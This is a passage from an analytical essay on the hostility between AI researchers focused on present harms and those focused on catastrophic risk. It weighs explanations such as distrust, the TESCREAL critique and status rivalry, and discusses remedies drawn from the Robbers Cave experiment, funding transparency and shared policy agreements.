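Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most detailed argument for distrust in a 2024 article in the journal First Monday. They examine the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They call the ideas behind this drive TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement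 of the twentieth century and keep many of its prejudices, and that followers of these ideas use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can develop safety protocols for those.

Like Gebru's earlier complaint about effective altruism, this argument doesn't depend on resources being fixed. The page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's institute, opens with a complaint about the money that big technology companies are "throwing" at AGI, not about grants for safety research. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise objects that companies constantly promote AGI as imminent, and that this skews debates about how AI is affecting society.

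The seven-part label covers people who want opposite things, which seriously weakens the argument. Prospect reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had embraced the word "TESCREAList". Andreessen wants AI to develop as fast as possible and has condemned people who fear its pace, while many catastrophic-risk researchers signed a letter asking laboratories to pause. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics inside and outside the catastrophic-risk community have complained that the label conflates separate ideas. The origins of an idea also don't determine whether it is true, so machines could escape human control whatever the politics of the people who first worried about it.

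Distrust does explain the hostility well, though. Gebru and Torres don't want anyone to build AGI, and many catastrophic-risk researchers don't want anyone to build it soon, or before anyone knows how to control it. With such similar demands, the two sides might be expected to cooperate. A belief that the other side is acting in bad faith explains why they treat each other as opponents more easily than scarcity, values or different estimates of the danger do.

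If distrust explains the attacks, critics will be gentler with people who warn of catastrophe but have no ties to effective altruism or the AI companies. The evidence for this is mixed. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and had no obvious ties to effective altruism, yet Mittelstadt and Wachter were scathing about his kind of warning because they thought it was wrong, whoever made it.

The complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much each explanation matters. They grouped the complaints under seven headings, five for present-harm researchers and two for catastrophic-risk researchers. Only one heading is mainly about resources. Two concern evidence and argument, and the other four concern the opponents themselves, including their narrow backgrounds, their integrity and their treatment of critics. The headings don't show how often people made each kind of complaint,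 but a theory that explains only the complaints about resources would leave most of the headings unexplained.

### Competition for status

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the distraction argument makes little sense if people mean it literally. Nobody says that talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, even though both take up space in the newspaper. If readers like stories about one, editors will probably print more about the other and cut stories on an unrelated topic such as property prices.

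Byrnes suggests that the two sides are really competing for group status. Accepting that AI might cause extinction means admitting that the people who warned about it for years were right. The public would then be more inclined to trust them on everything else, and less inclined to trust critics such as Gebru. Campaigners against police incompetence and police corruption don't compete in this way, because they are mostly the same people and gain or lose credibility together.

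One critic replied with another comparison. If newspapers were full of articles about police officers possessed by demons, a police reformer would call this a distraction from corruption simply because demons don't exist, and would want to say so clearly, however it affected anyone's status.

Byrnes answered that people are usually diplomatic about the odd beliefs of their allies. A climate scientist who meets environmentalists with mystical ideas about the Earth will probably praise their concern for forests and not criticise the mysticism. Similarly, a present-harm researcher could welcome the new public suspicion of AI companies and steer it towards copyright or bias. Contempt for the people talking about extinction suggests that the researcher doesn't regard them as allies. The critic replied that Gebru believes the movement does more harm than good, for example by helping to start OpenAI,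 so she has no reason to be diplomatic with the people in it.

The critic's last point seems right about Gebru, and it shows how hard it is to separate status from distrust. Byrnes belongs to the catastrophic-risk side, and the theory is flattering to that side because it treats critics' stated reasons as a cover for rivalry. Byrnes offers it only as a possible underlying factor.

Zero-sum bias would also be an odd explanation for conflict over status, because the top position among experts really is limited. If ministers decide that one group understands AI best, no other group can hold that position. Researchers who resent losing it would be right to see the other group's gain as their loss.

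If Byrnes is right, the same warning should provoke less anger when it comes from someone on the critic's own side, and hostility should fall when the two communities fight a common opponent. Nobody seems to have tested the first prediction experimentally. The campaign against the federal moratorium on state AI laws could have tested the second, since the AI Now Institute and catastrophic-risk campaigners both opposed the moratorium, but nobody measured their attitudes before and after. The two groups cooperated without settling their disagreement, which one would also expect if the disagreement were about facts or values.

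Bringing people together doesn't seem to be enough. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists to serve both fields, but an interviewee told Bo and colleagues that the attempts to connect them at its 2026 meeting "didn't quite work this year". They also found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others.

### What the critics gain

The crab-bucket pattern doesn't fit critics who win coverage, money or influence by attacking. The best-known critics do seem to have won some coverage. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of an event about the TESCREAL acronym, where the publisher introduced Gebru and Torres as "two influential and brilliant thinkers". The Prospect column used their term "in the same spirit". Jaiswal (2025) summarised Gebru and Torres's article in *The TESCREAL Bundle*,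 for readers of a Montreal website on AI ethics.

Not all of this is independent evidence. Torres already had a platform at Truthdig, having curated the series to which the event belonged. Gebru was famous well before coining the acronym. The $500,000 grants that DAIR and AI Now received from Humanity AI in 2026 are also ambiguous evidence, because foundations that want to limit the power of wealthy developers might have chosen both for their other work.

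Even so, critics who get articles and invitations out of a dispute are poor examples of crab mentality, because their gain doesn't have to come from the other side. A debate about TESCREAL gives effective altruists publicity too, and Andreessen's adoption of the label presumably spread it further. Gaining from a dispute also doesn't show that a critic joined it for that reason, since a sincere critic with a good argument attracts readers too.

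Much less is known about ordinary critics, such as those who wrote the 32 confrontational papers. An investigator could compare their later citations, grants and invitations with those of people who published in the same places in the same year without attacking anyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled papers, so part of the work is done. With so few papers, though, the comparison would reveal only a large difference. If the critics did no better than the comparison group, the crab-bucket pattern would become more plausible for them than it is for Gebru and Torres.

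### The missing survey

Zero-sum bias concerns what people believe, but nobody seems to have published a survey or interviews asking AI researchers whether they think the other community's gains come at their own expense. The evidence that they believe this is mostly public complaints. An editorial saying that some debates are starved of attention could reflect a mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, a correct judgment about press coverage, or a wish to say tactfully that the other field is nonsense.

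Existing surveys cover related topics but not this subject directly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, but they weren't asked what should have a lower priority. The definition of safety research was also broad enough to include policy research on maximising AI's public benefits, so someone mainly worried about bias could easily have agreed.

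A British survey had the opposite problem because it asked researchers to name only their biggest worry about AI, so they had to choose between worries even if they saw no competition between them. Only 3% named existential risk, but Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

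Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives two opposite views of whether concerns about present harms and future risks compete. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven called vague talk of future AI a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI authors, replied that different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Nobody knows how many researchers agree with either view.

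The questionnaire from Bo and colleagues comes closest to measuring how common the attacks are, because it reached both fields. It covered respondents' backgrounds, their methods, their ratings of four risks and the obstacles to their research, but not rivalry. Comparing the two camps may also be difficult, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area.

A better survey would have separate questions about grants, jobs, press coverage and ministers' time, because a researcher could be right that one side's gain is the other's loss for some of these and wrong for others. It would also cover both whether a rival's gain hurts respondents and whether a rival's loss helps them, since people who believe the first often don't believe the second. Respondents could also estimate how much of a particular grant would have gone to their own field if the other side had not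 received it. Comparing their estimates with the funder's records would help show whether their perceptions are accurate, which an agree-or-disagree question can't do.

The same people would need to say how likely they think a catastrophe is, whom they want AI policy to protect first, how far they trust the other side's funders, and whether they have criticised the other side in public. If a belief in a fixed pie still predicted attacks among people who answered the other questions similarly, zero-sum bias would have support it now lacks. If the belief no longer predicted attacks once trust was taken into account, it would probably be a result of the conflict. Either result would also help explain the silence in more than nine-tenths of the papers. Their authors may see no competition, or may see it and prefer to get on with their work.

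## What would reduce zero-sum thinking and the conflict

When Meegan reminded students that Guelph had no quota of high grades, about two-thirds of the very low predictions disappeared. If AI researchers quarrel because of the same mistake, a similar reminder might work on them. But accurate information about budgets would not fix a real shortage of seats at a summit, and someone who thinks the other community is dishonest is unlikely to trust its accounts. The right remedy depends on the cause, and most of the remedies for this conflict are still proposals.

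### Publishing who funds what

Correcting the belief that the two fields compete for the same money would require information about the funding of both. Manifund's bulletin lists the main donors to catastrophic-risk research, and a similar list for present-harm research would show researchers how few donors fund both. Funders could also publish how they would otherwise have spent the money. A present-harm researcher would have less reason to resent an alignment grant after learning that the money would otherwise have bought malaria nets.

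Meegan's students had no reason to doubt their own university's rules, but AI researchers would probably hear the correction from someone on the other side. Bristow and colleagues recommend adversarial collaborations, in which opponents jointly identify the disagreements that evidence could settle. They want people to test, among other claims, whether the two communities compete for resources. A list of grants would be harder to dismiss if members of both communities had checked it.

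Even an accurate list might make relations worse. It would show that most catastrophic-risk money was never likely to go to present-harm research, but also how much larger catastrophic-risk grants can be. A present-harm researcher who read it could stop believing that the other side had taken money from their field and still feel more unfairly treated than before.

The same message would be false for resources that really are limited. A present-harm researcher who loses the last seat at a congressional hearing to an alignment researcher has good reason to distrust anyone who denies the loss. Corrections therefore need to address each resource separately.

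Information may also have little effect while people are still fighting. Sherif observed in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that people tend to ignore favourable facts about a group they dislike, or reinterpret them to fit what they already think. He expected information to work better once the groups needed each other.

### Dividing what is scarce

A funder that supports both communities could reserve part of its budget for each, so that applicants compete only within their own field. Any rivalry between the fields would then be over the size of each part.

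The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried something similar with its separate groups of evaluators. When the fairness group fell below its planned minimum in 2025, a guarantee would have added only $200,000. But keeping that year's planned maximum of $4 million as a fixed limit in 2026 would have halved the group's recommendations. A guaranteed minimum with no maximum would protect the smaller field in a bad year and still let its funding grow. The fund's figures can't show whether the separate groups made applicants less hostile to one another.

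Joint calls for proposals go further, because neither community can win the money without the other. Roytburg and Miller propose something similar for conferences, with tracks, workshops and meetings for doctoral students that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Applicants to a joint call might add a token partner from the other field. Roytburg and Miller also want reviewers from both fields, who would be more likely to notice token partners. However, a mixed panel that funds only what every reviewer likes could reject the most original work from both sides.

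They also propose shared tests of AI systems. To pass, a model might have to both resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety rules) and treat demographic groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give reasons to expect conflicts between such goals, citing a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system's learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A shared test wouldn't remove these trade-offs, but it would stop a developer from passing one community's test by failing the other's without disclosing it.

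Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments assign different concerns to different teams within one institution. Officials working on discrimination would then keep their jobs and budget when a minister became interested in catastrophic risk, though the teams would still compete for the minister's time.

Press coverage is harder to divide because no single body controls it. In the Future of Life Institute (2018) essay, Krakovna suggested that the media could, in theory, give current concerns essentially all the airtime. That would end the competition by having one side withdraw, and few people who expect a catastrophe within ten years would accept that.

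### What happened at Robbers Cave

If the conflict comes from group rivalry, dividing the money fairly may not end it. Sherif's best-known experiment, held in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, tested whether hostile groups would make peace if they had to work together. The boys were 11 or 12, came from similar families and had never met. The staff split them into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and set them against each other in a truly zero-sum tournament, with prizes only for the winners. The boys were soon trading insults, fighting and raiding each other's cabins.

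Sherif first tried simple contact. The groups ate in the same dining room and watched a film together, but they used these occasions to abuse each other. The staff then gave them what Sherif called superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted to achieve but neither could achieve alone. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film, and repair the only vehicle that could fetch their food.

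Hostility fell sharply after several of these tasks. At the height of the conflict, boys in one group chose almost no friends from the other group. Afterwards, 23% of the friends they chose were from the other group, and for the second group the figure was 36%. The harshest judgments, such as that all the other boys were "stinkers", fell from 21% of ratings to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

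The experiment had no comparison group that spent the same days without shared tasks, so some of the improvement might have come with time. The staff had also helped create the conflict. Perry (2014) reports in *The view from the boys* that they manipulated scores to increase the rivalry, supplied matches for burning flags and let the Eagles win for fear that the losers would want to go home. The hostility may have faded partly because the adults stopped encouraging it. But the boys had kept fighting during the shared meals after the tournament ended.

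Sherif's conclusions also leave out a camp he ran in 1953 and later wrote off as a failure. The boys there had time to make friends before the staff separated them into groups, and competition didn't turn them into enemies. According to Perry, some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend the value of Sherif's work but consider this early period of friendship crucial, and note that a separate 1983 study found similar friendliness. Early friendship doesn't reliably prevent conflict, though. The boys at Sherif's first camp, in 1949, had also mixed before the groups formed, yet he later used a common enemy to reconcile them.

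If friendships formed early in a career help at all, joint doctoral programmes, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list among the options, might do more good than another meeting of senior researchers who have already chosen sides. Sherif's tasks are harder to copy because they had superordinate goals, which neither group could reach alone, whereas either AI community could write a report or a benchmark by itself. A bill that needs the votes of both communities' political allies is closer to a superordinate goal.

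The campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws gave the communities a goal of this kind, but it also united them against a common enemy. Sherif didn't use a common enemy at Robbers Cave, even though that had worked in 1949, because he thought uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

### One association for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is trying to bring the communities together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study of the divide at its second conference, in 2026. They praise the association as a first act of unification, but complain that its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that when the two are separated this way, each community usually states its priorities and nobody asks the difficult questions.

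One attendee thought the attempts to connect the fields in 2026 hadn't quite worked, as Sherif's dining-room result would predict. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers choose to attend and usually behave better than Sherif's subjects did. But because attendance is voluntary, the people who most despise the other field will probably stay away, which limits what a conference can do. The association might get further by giving its members a joint task, such as writing an audit standard that it would publish only if representatives of both fields approved it.

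### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

People with different values can sometimes want the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two communities use "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from constitutional law for agreements on what to do that leave the reasons unsettled. These suit cases where action is urgent and the underlying dispute has no foreseeable solution. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

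Suggested areas for agreement include military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing risky research. Another is the use of AI to monitor or manipulate people. Present-harm researchers object to how this is done now, while catastrophic-risk researchers fear that one generation could use it to impose its values on all later ones.

The table gives an invented example of a law on systems that monitor or influence large numbers of people.

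| Provision | A present-harm reason | A catastrophic-risk reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators must disclose who controls the system | Workers and tenants know whom to hold responsible | Regulators notice if one group is gaining control over a whole population |
| Independent auditors may test it | Audits can find discrimination and breaches of privacy | Audits can find abilities that the operator missed or hid |
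| A regulator may suspend it | People stop suffering the harm while the case continues | A small group has less chance to make its power permanent |

Both communities could support all three provisions without discussing the value of future generations. They might still disagree about which systems to cover. A present-harm researcher would want to include a landlord's cheap tenant-screening software, while a catastrophic-risk researcher might prefer auditors to spend their time on the most powerful systems. Stix and Maas acknowledge that parties who haven't examined their differences don't know when their agreement will break down.

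Agreeing too early also has a drawback. If the two communities settle on audits, they may never have the longer argument that would have led both to prefer a ban. If they agree only that AI should "respect human autonomy", they also miss that argument and don't get a usable law. Stix and Maas call this second outcome the worst of both worlds, so they want agreements to name specific measures.

Their evidence that cooperation helps comes from three earlier technologies. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. Biologists and lawyers set shared standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed closely on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

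These cases illustrate the argument but don't prove much. Many things besides scientists' unity affect whether two superpowers sign a treaty, and three examples can't show how often united experts fail. But the nanotechnology case suggests that outsiders can keep a quarrel going. Stix and Maas cite researchers who blame media coverage for turning uncertain questions into irreconcilable positions because controversy attracted audiences.

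### How each side's work could help the other

Some of the quarrel may come from misunderstanding. Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the near-term and long-term labels with four separate scales:

- how advanced the AI systems are
- how far into the future their effects reach
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a dispute from 2016 to show why this matters. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon as evidence against Bostrom's warnings. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about whether work on the danger was already important and feasible. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and to find out the reasons for other people's priorities. This is sensible advice, but the worst attacks came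 after they gave it, and clearer terms won't satisfy someone who understands the other side and still objects.

Separating the scales also draws attention to the long-term consequences of current systems, which neither old label covers well. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices caused by today's algorithms could make inequality permanent. Stix and Maas add that present problems such as disinformation can leave a society less able to deal with more dangerous AI later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work in which Kasirzadeh treats algorithmic bias and loss of control as stages of one process by which people lose power over decisions that affect them.

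If present harms make a catastrophe more likely, work on them is partly catastrophic-risk research, and the two causes complement each other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that catastrophic-risk researchers should care about current policies and collaborations because these could shape what happens later, and that present-harm researchers could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

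The argument works best for harms that weaken institutions. Disinformation that damages elections could plausibly make it harder to govern advanced AI, but the link is much weaker for a biased loan program at one bank. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may think that later events will outweigh the effects of both. Researchers on present harms may also dislike the implication that discrimination matters because it could contribute to something worse.

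### A coalition against the companies

A more ambitious proposal is to unite the communities politically against the power of a few AI companies. Its supporters argue that the same companies are responsible whether their models turn out to be crude imitators of text or nearly superintelligent, so both communities would benefit from slower development, less hype and more public control. The coalition would use lawsuits, protests, competition law and limits on computing power, and its members could still disagree about which harm was worst.

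This proposal would suit people in both communities who already want to stop the race to build more powerful systems. But it would divide catastrophic-risk researchers, many of whom work for the companies building those systems or depend on access to their models. The proposal also gives too little weight to the size of the danger. If extinction is a serious possibility, halting research could be justified even if the losses were enormous. If it isn't, the remaining harms might call for rules on particular uses of AI, which would preserve more of AI's benefits.

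Supporters of an AI coalition point to solar geoengineering, which they say a much smaller coalition held back for at least a decade. However, an AI coalition would face far stronger opponents, because the United States and China both treat leadership in AI as a national interest.

### Earning some trust

None of these measures will achieve much if each side believes the other is acting in bad faith. Bristow and colleagues encourage people to act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. A present-harm researcher might acknowledge that recent progress in AI isn't all hype, or a catastrophic-risk researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss discrimination. Such statements are more believable than general praise for cooperation because they may make the speaker less popular.

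Concessions can also alienate the speaker's own side. Sherif warned that followers may abandon a leader whose peace offers are too far out of step with the group. A well-known critic of AI hype who conceded a great deal to the other community might lose influence in their own.

Some concessions would also require people to say things they don't believe. Bristow and colleagues report that some present-harm researchers want the other side to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A catastrophic-risk researcher who has read Swoboda and colleagues could doubt that such talk benefits them. It would be easier for researchers to disclose their funding and company ties, since they wouldn't have to agree about the effects of either.

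### Reasons to stay apart

Some researchers oppose bringing the two sides together, or deny that both have something valuable to offer. Bristow and colleagues believe this is a minority view, but cite no survey. The objection deserves an answer either way, because a union could do harm even if everyone joined it in good faith.

An alliance between the two communities would find it easiest to campaign for whatever offends nobody. Present-harm researchers might drop their criticism of effective altruism, and catastrophic-risk researchers might stop mentioning extinction because their allies find it absurd. Both communities would then have more supporters but make weaker demands.

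Separate communities can also correct each other's mistakes. If catastrophic-risk researchers are wrong about how capable AI will become, somebody outside their funding and social circles is more likely to say so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that a forced synthesis could weaken independent lines of research, and Stix and Maas consider variety good for a field and don't want a full merger. Staying separate matters more when one side has much more money, since the poorer side would find it harder to criticise the richer one after a merger.

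The better-funded side could also adopt the other side's language without changing its plans. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may mention the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover". A laboratory could add a page on fairness to its safety report and cite it whenever anyone complained about discrimination. A simple check is whether the partnership has ever changed a budget, a release date or a test that a model must pass.

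For these reasons, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather the two groups work on shared problems than merge their communities or moral outlooks. One of their five suggestions is to study failures that affect many AI systems at once. If hundreds of employers use hiring tools built on one model, a single flaw could make all of them reject the same applicant. A flaw shared by the AI agents that run a country's power stations could cause a disaster. The two cases need some of the same research, yet only six of the papers that dealt seriously with both fields' concerns touched on the subject.

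The communities could work on such a problem without liking each other or settling who deserves more attention. But sharing a subject doesn't guarantee cooperation. Reward modelling appears in a quarter of the papers that join the two fields' concerns, but it is also a common subject in papers that attack the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases in which the fields' goals may be incompatible or zero-sum, so their proposal offers little help when, for example, a minister has time for only one bill.
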